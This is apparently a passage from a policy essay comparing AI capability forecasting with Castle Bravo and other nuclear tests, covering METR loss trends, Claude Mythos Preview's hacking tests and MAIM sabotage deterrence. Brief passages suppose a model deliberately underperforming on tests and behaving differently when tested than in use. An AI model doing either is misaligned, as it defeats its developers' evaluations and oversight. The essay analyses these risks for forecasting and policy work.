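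The figures surprised many outsiders. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed them in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. This means that the typical probability a model gave to the correct next piece of text rose by about 2 percent a year before the change and about 17 percent a year afterward. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown, because each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the last.

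Extending the old trend from February to November 2026 gives an expected fall in loss of about 0.02, but on METR's fitted line the loss fell by about 0.12. The old trend line was drawn outside OpenAI. OpenAI's own researchers may have predicted each loss accurately, since they knew how much compute they were about to use and which new methods they had developed. Raschka wanted to see the same chart with compute in place of dates, which would show whether the models had departed from a scaling law or OpenAI had moved along one faster.

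One commenter, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* for an ordinary explanation, which is that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from about March 2026 in much the same terms. GPT-4.5 also supports this explanation. If OpenAI had already reached GPT-5.5's level of loss in early 2025 and then gone back to models with a higher loss, part of the later fall only returned the loss to its earlier level. This can't explain the whole fall, because the loss kept falling well below that level.

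The measurements may also exaggerate the change. Don't Worry About the Vase reports a concern that OpenAI did not correct for the new way of dividing text into pieces that it adopted with GPT-4o in 2024. The new pieces are longer on average and so harder to predict, which would make progress before 2026 look slower than it was. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve was an artifact, and OpenAI acknowledges that it used a small amount of test text. The newsletter's author doubts that this accounts for the acceleration.

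Other measures of ability did not speed up in the same way. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article, reports that METR researchers suggested a possible explanation on 5 December. Models may differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, which could hide the improvement in loss. METR presents this as a hypothesis that it has reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

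Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, commented on OpenAI's chart that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. He is probably right about most abilities, but he exaggerates, since OpenAI's HumanEval forecasts came close to predicting this for one narrow skill.

Lorica reports that Pachocki also thinks a burst of breakthroughs in model training methods could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries. This forecast is hard to score because "could" is compatible with any outcome.

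OpenAI and Anthropic have published losses, and developers publish test scores in system cards, the long documents they release with new models. These results can't show how accurate a developer's forecasts were unless the developer also wrote down the forecasts beforehand and published them, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. Without both the forecasts and the results, outsiders can't make even the kind of rough count of surprises that JASON attempted for nuclear tests.

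### Outside trend lines

Outsiders without a developer's internal data usually plot test results against release dates and extend the line. METR does this with the time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete about half the time. It originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons* reports a later estimate of about three and a half months, based on models from 2024 onward.

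The old rate means growth of about 3.3 times a year, and the new one about 10 times. A forecast based on the old rate would have been too low by a factor of about 3 after one year and about 10 after two. METR had warned in its original report that progress might have sped up in 2024, but it had only six data points to support that.

Such trends tend to change when developers adopt a new method. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of four measures of ability around the time reasoning models arrived. Progress on the fourth did not speed up, perhaps because models get only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. A forecaster's estimate of how fast AI was improving therefore depended partly on which tests they chose.

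An industry-wide trend line can also hide differences between companies. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Many people attributed Anthropic's speedup to AI models helping with the research. nostalgebraist suspects that it came from large-scale reinforcement learning, which had benefited OpenAI earlier. If so, it would be a mistake to add the two speedups together and forecast a third.

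### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would give only selected organizations access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because the model was so good at hacking. Those organizations would use it to find and fix flaws in their software. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model and called it a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. In controlled tests it could carry out multi-stage attacks that would take human professionals days. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginners' exercises.

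Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cybersecurity tests to compare Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. The tests mostly measure how well a model can exploit a flaw once someone has described it. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

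The evidence that Mythos Preview is good at finding new flaws is weaker. Across 21 large organizations, recorded serious flaws were 142 percent above the 2025 average in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use, so people were searching much harder than before, and older models might have found many of the same flaws. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already checked.

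Even the timing of a test could change the result. An early version of Mythos Preview was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, while the version that Anthropic gave to outside organizations in April was much better. A developer who judged the finished model by tests of the early version would have badly underestimated it. Some older tests also failed to show the difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 because both models scored close to the maximum.

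*Claude Mythos #3*, a post on Don't Worry About the Vase, argues that Mythos was not a break in the trend given its larger size and the time that had passed, but that Anthropic's renewed ability to build larger models was itself effectively a break. Anthropic knew the model's size long before the public did, so it was in a much better position to expect the jump. Epoch's seven-month figure measures how far the model departed from an outside trend line, not whether Anthropic was surprised.

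### Forecasting behavior

Scaling laws do little to predict what a model will do with its abilities. Suppose a new model quietly does worse work on some tasks than it could. If this behavior arises during reinforcement learning, the developer can't predict it from the pretraining loss. Earlier and smaller models may not behave this way, leaving the developer no trend to extrapolate, just as OpenAI had none for programming problems that its small models never solved.

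Test scores could also mislead the developer, because a low score looks the same whether the model can't do a task or doesn't try. To tell the difference, the developer would have to compare tasks that differ only in whatever triggers the lack of effort, which it could do only if it already suspected what the trigger was.

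## Whether the Castle Bravo comparison holds for AI

Writers on AI risk often cite Castle Bravo as a warning that experts can misjudge what they are building. They draw different lessons from it, but the best-known accounts all repeat the lithium-7 explanation, which Bates and Chadwick rejected in 2024. Some of these writers' arguments depend on that explanation, while others depend only on the forecast having been wrong and may be stronger if nobody knows why it was.

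### When a safety argument might be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, asked how far to trust a calculation that a disaster is extremely unlikely, such as the claim that a particle collider will not destroy the Earth. Such a calculation gives the probability of disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. If *X* is the disaster and *A* means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

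*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X*|*A*) × *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X*|not *A*) × *P*(not *A*)

Here *P*(*X*|*A*) is the probability of disaster if the argument is sound. Suppose a safety report puts this at one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is. Then:

*P*(*X*) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

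The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Arguments may be flawed more often than one time in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model of biomedical papers, which suggests that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of them if all journals received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Many flawed papers never need retracting. The chance of disaster if the argument is flawed is much harder to estimate.

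The correction matters most when the reported risk is tiny. In the table, both chances stay at one in a thousand and only the reported risk changes.

| Risk in the report | Risk after the correction | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | About 1 in a million | 1,000 times higher |
| 1 in a million | About 2 in a million | Twice as high |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | None |
| 1 in 10 | 9.99 percent | Slightly lower |

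This limits what the formula can add to the debate about AI. As *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out, the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Someone who already puts the risk at 10 percent learns little from hearing that their argument may be flawed, since the true risk could be lower as well as higher. The formula is more useful for testing assurances of safety, such as a developer's claim that a new model has almost no chance of causing a catastrophe.

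One objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is safe. Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause the disaster, so the two risks cancel. They also allow for error in their own argument. Even if there is a 90 percent chance that they are wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion should stand, the combined estimate is about one in 10 million, still a hundred times the report's.

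Ord and colleagues divide a scientific argument into theory, model and calculation, any of which can fail. They give Bravo as an example of a failed model. They say that the designers understood the theory but left out lithium-7, and that lithium-7 then supplied most of the energy. If lithium-7 contributed little, this explanation is wrong. The mistake may still have been in the model, but it could also have been in the data on how materials behave under pressure or in the calculation.

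Their main point still holds, and it is stronger because the cause of the error is unknown. In *The Black Hole Case*, the law professor Eric Johnson uses the same formula to argue that judges should discount experts' assurances about safety. Johnson imagines a scientist objecting, "If I've made a mistake, then point it out to me." Bravo is now a good answer to that objection because the forecast was clearly wrong, yet seventy years later physicists with far better data and computers can only guess at the mistake. A reviewer in 1954 would have had little chance of finding it, so a review that found no mistake would have been weak evidence that the forecast was sound.

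Still, the designers' yield forecast gave a best estimate and an upper limit that roughly held, rather than claiming that something was extremely unlikely. Bravo's fallout forecast fits the formula better, because it was an argument that the inhabited islands were safe. Ord and colleagues recommend backing up such an argument with an independent one, so that both would have to fail. The planners had something like this in the Navy laboratory's separate forecast, but neither forecast allowed for so wide a cloud in the stratosphere. AI developers could make the same kind of mistake if they ran two sets of tests that each gave a model an hour to work, since neither would show what it can do in a week.

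A flawed argument can also reach the right conclusion. Before a collider on Long Island started up, physicists argued that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars. They put the risk of disaster below two in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the argument, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3 percent chance that it is flawed. The argument did have a flaw, because people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, which makes the Earth's survival weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had run for five years. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year.

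### Whether the air would burn

Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, discusses Bravo alongside a calculation that turned out to be right. In the summer of 1942, Oppenheimer and other physicists met in Berkeley to discuss how a fission bomb might ignite a hydrogen bomb. Teller asked whether the heat could also make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, starting a reaction that would spread around the world. Oppenheimer took the question to his superior, Arthur Compton, who later recalled thinking that this would be "the ultimate catastrophe".

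Bethe and Teller remembered the episode differently. Bethe laughed at the idea and called it "absolute nonsense" in an interview with Horgan (*Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*). According to Nautilus, he had found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations. Teller recalled in an interview for Web of Stories that Compton took the danger seriously enough to use it as a main argument for giving the bomb designers a separate laboratory.

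A reaction can spread through the air only if each newly heated region produces energy faster than it loses it. Fusing nitrogen nuclei would produce energy, while fast electrons would lose it as radiation, which escapes because air is transparent. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin compared the two rates in a 1946 report. Where they were unsure, they exaggerated the danger. For example, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei would fuse far more readily than was likely, and that each fusion would release about as much energy as it could.

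Even so, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. At roughly 100 billion degrees, far hotter than the inside of any bomb, they were still about 1.6 times as large. According to the report's summary, reprinted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, heating enough air to that temperature would take a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic meters. Even then, the electrons would lose more energy to light.

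Ord is glad the scientists checked, but doubts they checked well enough. Secrecy prevented any outside review, and they had a motive to conclude that the bomb was safe to test. He thinks the chance of a major error should have been below 1 percent. American weapons scientists later made such an error with Bravo, even though they had spent longer on the calculation and knew more about fusion.

The modern simulations contradict Ord's claim that lithium-7 contributed more energy to Bravo than lithium-6 did. But his argument depends only on the designers having misjudged Bravo's yield, and the other tests that surprised their designers also support it.

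But the Bravo forecast was a best estimate, which can easily be too low, whereas the ignition calculation was a deliberately pessimistic limit. The fairer comparison is with Bravo's upper limit. A pessimistic calculation can still fail by leaving something out, as the fallout forecast did despite its safety margins. In 1946, Teller and his colleagues acknowledged that they could not rule out some less simple way for the air to burn, and they wanted more work on the problem because they had so little experimental data. Ord suggests that the wartime project could have asked one team to make the best case against testing and another to redo the analysis from scratch. That would have been cheap compared with the rest of the project.

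In 2026, staff at several leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development, according to Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. An OpenAI researcher who commented on the statement feared that rivalry with China would push developers into excessive risks, much as the Manhattan Project had tested its bomb despite the fear of igniting the air. This comparison leaves out the physicists' calculation, which had given them good reason by the time of the Trinity test to think that the air would not burn. They could check because they knew which reaction to fear and which equations governed it, but AI developers worried about a catastrophe have no comparable equations.

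### Dangers latent in nature

*Which Future?* (2026), by the physicist Michael Nielsen, opens with Bravo as a case in which outstanding scientists missed "a deadly possibility latent in nature". He worries that very capable AI will uncover many more such possibilities, some cheap to exploit and hard to defend against. Making an AI system obey its users would not remove this danger, because the understanding of biology that helps people design gene therapies could also help them design a pandemic virus. Nielsen calls the general pattern "the Castle Bravo problem" and also finds it in asbestos, leaded gasoline and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

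Of all these uses of Bravo, Nielsen's depends most on lithium-7. A supposedly inert material that turns out to be powerful fuel is the kind of hidden possibility he means. If lithium-7 added little, the designers may only have misestimated a process they already knew about. They had also set out to build a bomb of several megatons, so they expected it to be very destructive. Some other overlooked process could explain the unexpectedly high yield, but nobody has shown that.

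Asbestos and leaded gasoline illustrate Nielsen's broader argument well enough without Bravo. In March 2026 he added a correction about the Comet, an early jet airliner, after a reader told him that its square windows had not caused its crashes. The lithium-7 story about Bravo is as popular as the window story and probably as wrong, but he still presents it as fact in the essay.

Stirling Colgate designed instruments to record how Bravo's reactions unfolded. According to the *Biographical Memoir of Stirling Colgate* (2020), he began by asking theorists at Los Alamos which measurements would explain a yield much lower than predicted. The same instruments would also have recorded useful data on a high yield, but the focus on a low one may help explain why Bravo's high yield is still a puzzle. An AI developer could easily do the same by investigating a model only when it scores below its target.

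### Fermi's reactor

*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* is part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about the dangers of superhuman AI. It describes how Enrico Fermi's team started the first nuclear reactor on 2 December 1942, under the stands of a sports ground at the University of Chicago. The reactor was a pile of graphite and uranium with no containment building. Fermi predicted that the radioactivity would climb without leveling off, then had a control rod pulled out another twelve inches. The radioactivity doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, increasing about 16,000-fold, before he shut the reactor down.

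Each generation of neutrons in Fermi's reactor was 1.0006 times as large as the one before. At about 1.0065, the reaction would have grown too fast for anyone to stop. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that Fermi avoided disaster because he understood the reaction in advance, and that nobody understands AI even a fraction as well. They add that Fermi could still have met an unknown phenomenon, as they believe Castle Bravo's designers did with lithium-7.

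The caveat still holds without lithium-7, but it now counts against part of the supplement's argument. Bravo's designers also had a well-developed theory, yet they underestimated the yield by a factor of 2.5. Besides understanding the reaction, Fermi could increase it in small steps, measure it and push the rod back in. Bravo's designers could not detonate part of their device, measure the result and then decide whether to continue. The supplement probably gives too much credit to Fermi's theory and too little to his gradual approach.

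Fermi needed the theory to know where to stop, though. Activity in the smaller piles had leveled off, so anyone extrapolating only from them would have expected the large one to level off too. AI developers can also proceed in steps, but they have no theory for predicting whether or where they will reach a similar threshold.

### How a model differs from a bomb

A bomb has one yield, which its makers can measure within days, whereas an AI model has many abilities, and its performance depends on its instructions, its tools and how long it has to work. A developer can calculate how many times too high or low its forecast was for one test score, but not for the model as a whole. Users may also discover an ability months after release, when someone finds a better way to draw it out. A model could therefore greatly exceed its developer's forecast without the developer noticing, which was hardly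 possible at Bikini.

Another difference is that a bomb's fuel limits its yield, while no known law sets a comparable limit on what an AI model of a given size can do. Bomb designers could also start from equations for known physical processes, even if they solved them badly, whereas AI developers mostly have to extrapolate from smaller models.

AI is easier to test in stages than a bomb. A developer can test a half-trained model, stop the training, keep the finished model isolated, and then release it to a few users. Bravo's designers couldn't pause the explosion at 2 Mt, when they might have seen that the yield was running ahead of the forecast. This advantage is large, but it depends on frequent tests that bring out what the model can do. A model might also behave differently in a test than in ordinary use, a problem that bomb designers never had. If something goes wrong, the developer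 can withdraw the model, unless it has published the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy.

Ord lists some of the good reasons to distrust nuclear comparisons. Governments built the atomic bomb as a weapon during a world war, while companies are building AI, mostly for other purposes. He recommends using the bomb's history for hints about dangers and strategies, not as a map. Nielsen argues that people who learn to control something for good can often turn the same dial the other way, but he concedes that the image of a dial does not directly fit a nuclear weapon, which depends on an abrupt transition to a runaway chain reaction.

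A single test such as Bravo also can't show how often developers misjudge their work or in which direction. People remember Bravo because the explosion was enormous and hurt people. Someone who expected AI to disappoint could just as easily cite Castle Koon, which fell far short of its predicted yield.

Bravo's high yield is also an odd parallel for the fear that an AI system will do something its developers never wanted. The bomb did what its designers built it to do, only more powerfully. The fallout is a closer parallel, because nobody wanted it to land on Rongelap and the planners had believed it wouldn't.

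## What designers' uncertainty means for a rival

A government that fears a rival's new weapon will usually try to find out what the weapon's designers expect it to do. If it obtains their forecast before a test, it also inherits any error in that forecast. For example, if a Soviet agent had copied the American test schedule of January 1954, which put Castle Bravo at 6 Mt, the Soviet government would have been as wrong about the bomb's yield as Los Alamos was.

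### Combining the two errors

A rival's estimate can be wrong because the designers have misjudged the device or because the rival has misjudged what the designers think. The two factor errors multiply, so it is easiest to work with their logarithms, which add. Suppose designers are typically off by a factor *d* and outsiders typically add a factor *s*. If the errors are independent, the combined factor *c* follows from:

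(ln *c*)² = (ln *d*)² + (ln *s*)²

With Bravo's 2.5 for the designers and 2 for the outsiders, this gives:

(ln *c*)² = 0.916² + 0.693² = 1.32

*c* = 3.2

The combined error is less than 2.5 × 2 = 5 because the two errors sometimes run in opposite directions and partly cancel. "Typically" here means about two times in three, so a rival who believed the forecast was 6 Mt should have expected a yield between 1.9 and 19 Mt. Even if spying had revealed the forecast exactly, the error would still have been a factor of 2.5, for a range of 2.4 to 15 Mt.

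An error of a factor of 2.5 is plausible for a new kind of device. For the more familiar fission devices that Los Alamos tested in 1953, the typical error was a factor of about 1.3. The table gives the combined error for both.

| Error that outsiders add | Familiar device (designers off by 1.3) | New device (designers off by 2.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.1 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| 1.4 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
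| None | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Spying is therefore more useful against a program that understands its own devices than against one trying something new, which is probably when a rival is most worried.

A spy would also benefit from learning how uncertain the designers were. An agent who had read the telegram giving Bravo's upper limit would have known not to rely on the 6 Mt figure.

### When a rival can do better

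A rival who understands the physics better can correct the designers' mistake. By 1957 the United States had tested several two-stage bombs, so American physicists who had seen the plans for Britain's Grapple devices might well have forecast their yields more accurately than the British did.

A rival can also combine several sources. If its own physicists make an independent forecast that is typically off by a factor of 2.5, averaging the logarithms of that forecast and the stolen one reduces the typical error to a factor of 1.9. But this works only if the two teams make different mistakes. If both use the same poor equation of state, the average could be as wrong as either forecast. A second spy who copies the same document helps correct only copying errors.

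After a test, the rival can measure the yield from seismic waves or debris, so it no longer needs the designers' forecast. A measurement accurate to within a factor of 2 is better than a perfect copy of a forecast that is off by a factor of 2.5. Cooperation can improve the measurement, as it did in the 1988 joint experiment.

### AI has no seismic wave

Training an AI model produces no signal like a seismic wave from which a distant government could estimate how capable the model is. Other governments can test a model once its developer releases it, but the developer may keep its strongest models to itself. In *AI and International Security*, a 2026 paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues warn that a rival may find it essentially impossible to see advances made inside a small data center.

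The developer has no single measurement to rely on either. *Refining MAIM*, an essay by David Abecassis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that developers have been unable to predict how good their next model will be at finding flaws in software. Further training and better tools can also add abilities to a model after its developer has tested it. Pruet and colleagues add that models can do many tasks only when they have enough computing power to reason at length, so a test that uses little computing power may miss abilities that a larger one would find. A foreign government faces the same uncertainty and also has to watch from a distance.

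Pruet and colleagues found similar uncertainty when they interviewed senior figures in American national security, including leaders of Los Alamos. None was confident of predicting how AI would affect national security. Jack Shanahan, a retired general, said decision-makers hear both that AI will end the human race and that it "can't add 4 digit numbers".

A rival that steals specialists' forecasts may still not know which to believe, because even specialists writing for the same volume can disagree widely. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is 15 to 30 years away. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more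 cheaply than people.

### Deterrence by sabotage

One widely discussed proposal would have governments act on such forecasts. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang consider what might happen if one country came close to building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. That country might come to dominate the others or lose control of the AI. Either outcome would threaten its rivals' survival, so they would try to sabotage the project before it succeeded.

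Hendrycks and colleagues think governments could turn this danger into a fairly stable form of deterrence, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Each side would know that a bid for dominance would provoke sabotage, so neither would make one. The sabotage would escalate from covert interference in a training run to cyberattacks, strikes on data centers and perhaps wider hostilities, and the other side could back down at each step. To make needless escalation less likely, states would talk about their red lines, build data centers away from cities, and allow inspections.

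The name MAIM alludes to mutual assured destruction, but MAIM depends much more on forecasts than nuclear deterrence does. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that has already happened, while MAIM threatens an attack because of what a project might produce. Its main red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which many AI systems design their successors without human researchers.

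Hendrycks and colleagues note that training results are hard to predict even without bugs, which helps saboteurs avoid detection because a sabotaged run can look like bad luck. But a developer whose model disappoints for ordinary reasons may also suspect sabotage and retaliate.

### False alarms and missed warnings

A hypothetical example shows how the developer's uncertainty affects such a threat. Suppose two countries agree that a model is dangerous if it would make AI research more than ten times as fast. The developer forecasts the speedup before training, and the forecast is typically off by a factor of 2.5, too high as often as too low. The rival has a spy who might not report the forecast accurately.

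| Forecast speedup | Chance of exceeding 10 if the spy is perfect | Chance if the spy adds a factor of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 8% |
| 5 | 22% | 27% |
| 10 | 50% | 50% |
| 20 | 78% | 73% |
| 50 | 96% | 92% |

Suppose the rival attacks whenever the forecast is above 10. There is a 22 percent chance that an attack at a forecast of 20 is a false alarm (the model would have been harmless), and the same chance that holding back at a forecast of 5 is a missed warning (the model will be dangerous). Perfect spying reduces both risks only from 27 percent to 22.

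The rival could choose a different trigger, but fewer missed warnings would mean more false alarms. If *p* is the chance that the model is dangerous, attacking makes sense when:

*p* × cost of a missed warning > (1 − *p*) × cost of a false alarm

A government that thinks a missed warning would be nine times as bad as a false alarm should attack once *p* exceeds 10 percent. With perfect spying, it would reach that threshold at a forecast of about 3.1, far below the agreed limit. Nine in ten attacks at that forecast would be needless. If developers' forecasts were typically off by only 1.3, the threshold would rise to a forecast of about 7. More accurate forecasts would therefore make the developer safer from attack, even if a spy read them all.

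Deterrence also works badly on a developer that does not know it is exceeding the limit. A company that forecast a speedup of 5 would believe it was within the limit, so a threat against models above 10 would give it no reason to stop. To keep the risk of accidentally exceeding the limit below 10 percent, it would have to give up any project with a forecast above about 3.1.

Each side might also attack early because it expects the other to do so, as Jason Ross Arnold describes in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). In the example, a developer that knows its rival will attack at a forecast of 3.1 has a motive to strike first, even if it thinks its own model will be harmless.

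### The critics and the replies

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) warned in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary from the research institute RAND, that MAIM could become a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" because it would be so hard to know when a rival's project had become dangerous. The low trigger in the example shows how this could happen even between governments that calculate carefully and have excellent spies.

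MIRI doubts that the red line can work. Fully automated research might come so close to superintelligence that nobody would have time to react, and a country could approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. Sabotage would probably only delay a project, which might not deter a government that hoped to dominate the world. Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power that frontier AI requires.

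One advantage of limiting chips is that inspectors can count them without having to predict what a model will do. But whoever sets the limit still has to predict how much computing power is dangerous. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised many American developers and officials with how little computing power it had needed for its newly released R1 model. A limit on chips could be out of date soon after governments agree on it.

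In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not anyone adopted MAIM. This is partly right, since developers would misjudge their models anyway. But under a policy of sabotage, a wrong forecast can lead to an attack, so the policy has to allow for such mistakes.

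They also argue that a red line can deter without being precise. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tried to find out exactly how destructive it would have to be. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* gives a similar example. Russia does not know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its jets, but the uncertainty still discourages incursions. Both limits work despite being vague, but an AI developer may not know how close its model is to the line, whereas a pilot knows where the jet is.

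Hendrycks and Khoja's best reply is that most projections have an intelligence recursion taking months or years to produce superintelligence, rather than days. If so, both sides could replace early forecasts with measurements as the work went on. Early, limited sabotage could also show a developer what its rival would not tolerate, but only if the developer recognized it as sabotage.

Delaney doubts that the proposal would work but does not dismiss it. He puts the chance that China would expect a lone American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless at 70 percent. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that its attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that all three would happen. He also points out that predicting the effects of an unprecedented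 technology is far harder than spying on current work, so China could know exactly what American developers were doing and still fail to foresee the result.

In 2026 several writers looked for strategies that depend less on forecasts. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects and make their own societies harder to harm. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small, uneven steps, with no single moment at which an attack would make sense. Frelinger and Mueller, in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also base their strategy on resilience, which the United States would build whatever course AI takes.

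A strong argument for resilience is that it is useful even if every forecast turns out to be wrong. Mazarr's confidence that progress will be gradual is less well supported, because it is a forecast. Progress can also speed up abruptly, as METR found when it analyzed the pretraining losses that OpenAI published in November 2026.

Pruet and colleagues explain that a lagging country's incentive to attack depends on how AI improves as computing power grows. If the improvement is gradual, the country loses more by attacking than by waiting. If small increases in computing power bring sudden jumps, it has a stronger reason to attack before the leader makes one. Nobody knows which case applies, and Pruet and colleagues suggest that this uncertainty may have produced a "false stability", in which governments put off costly preparations because the danger is unclear.

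Uncertainty can also restrain the leading country. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI could not give a country a reliable way to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once, partly because nobody could test such an attack under real conditions. The leading country's officials would have good reason to hesitate if they remembered how Los Alamos misjudged its untested W52 warhead. But another contributor, Karl Mueller, points out that the rival may attack anyway if it believes the leading country is close to having that ability.

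### Bluff and sincere error

A developer can also mislead its rivals on purpose. It might understate its progress to avoid sabotage, which AI Frontiers suggests China could do with a disinformation campaign. Or it might overstate its progress to impress investors or allies, as the British government did with the first Grapple tests. From outside, a lie and an honest mistake can look the same, because both leave a gap between the forecast and the result. If Livermore had announced its forecast for Castle Koon, which was sincere but far too high, foreign analysts could easily have taken it for a bluff.

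If a developer's forecast turns out to be too low, how much a rival should suspect a lie depends on how accurate the developer's forecasts normally are. Suppose a company says its model will make AI research 5 times as fast, and the true figure turns out to be 12. If honest forecasts are typically off by a factor of 2.5, about 17 percent of them will be too low by at least this much. A rival that had put the chance of a lie at 10 percent should now raise it to about 40 percent, assuming that a liar would always understate the figure by at least this much. An honest mistake would still be more likely. If honest forecasts were typically off by a factor of only 1.3, fewer than one in 2,000 would be this much too low, and a lie would be almost certain.

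So a developer that forecasts badly can lie more safely, and it is also less able to prove that it is honest.

Threats can also be hard to interpret. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that it did not act on, so the United States might mistake a serious threat of sabotage for a bluff.

Leaders cannot reliably forecast even their own country's intentions, just as weapons designers cannot always predict how their own devices will perform. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could reassure its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A president might promise this sincerely, but a later president might break the promise, or the same president might change after gaining so much power.

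Patell and Guest suggest commitments that would be damaging to break. They admit that the rewards of dominance might outweigh almost any damage, but they think realistic uncertainty makes the problem easier. If an adversary doubts that AI could give anyone decisive power, or that the United States would misuse it, a modest reassurance may be enough to prevent a war.

People's actions when they have something to lose are often better evidence of what they believe than their announcements. Before Bravo the task force positioned most of its aircraft for a yield of 20 Mt, which shows that its planners took the chance of a very high yield seriously. A company that privately expected a dangerous model might likewise strengthen its security before training finished, but it might also do so because it feared ordinary thieves. Hendrycks and Khoja also warn that rivals could see heavy protection against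 sabotage as a drastic escalation.

### What could help

A developer could write down its forecasts before each training run and store them where it cannot change them. To keep them private at first, it could publish only a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the document, and release the document after testing the model. Anyone could then recalculate the code to check that the developer had not altered the forecasts. The developer would also have to release every forecast it had stored, so that readers would not be left wondering, as they were with OpenAI's GPT-4 forecasts, whether failures had been omitted.

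After ten training runs, a rival could estimate the company's typical factor error reasonably well. If the true figure was 2.5, the estimate would probably fall between 2 and 3. The estimate would help both sides decide how far below a red line a project should stay. It would not always expose a liar, because honest mistakes can all fall on the same side of the truth. The forecasts for Bravo, Romeo and Union were all too low, probably for the same reason.

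Staged tests can reduce the developer's prediction error. Suppose a training run has four stages, each adding an independent error of the same size, and the combined error is typically a factor of 2.5. A developer who tests the model accurately after the third stage has only the last stage left to predict, so the typical error falls to a factor of 1.6. The developer can also stop there if the result is alarming. But as MIRI pointed out, later training or better tools may take a model past a limit that it was safely below in every test.

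Such tests also take time. According to Brundage, outside testers used to have months with some models before release, but by 2025 they had only days or weeks, partly because of competition. This is a problem for Kreps's argument that a faster, more open race to AGI would be safer because it would shorten the period in which governments misjudge each other. A faster race would leave developers less time to find out what their own models can do, and even in an open race they cannot share what they have not found out.

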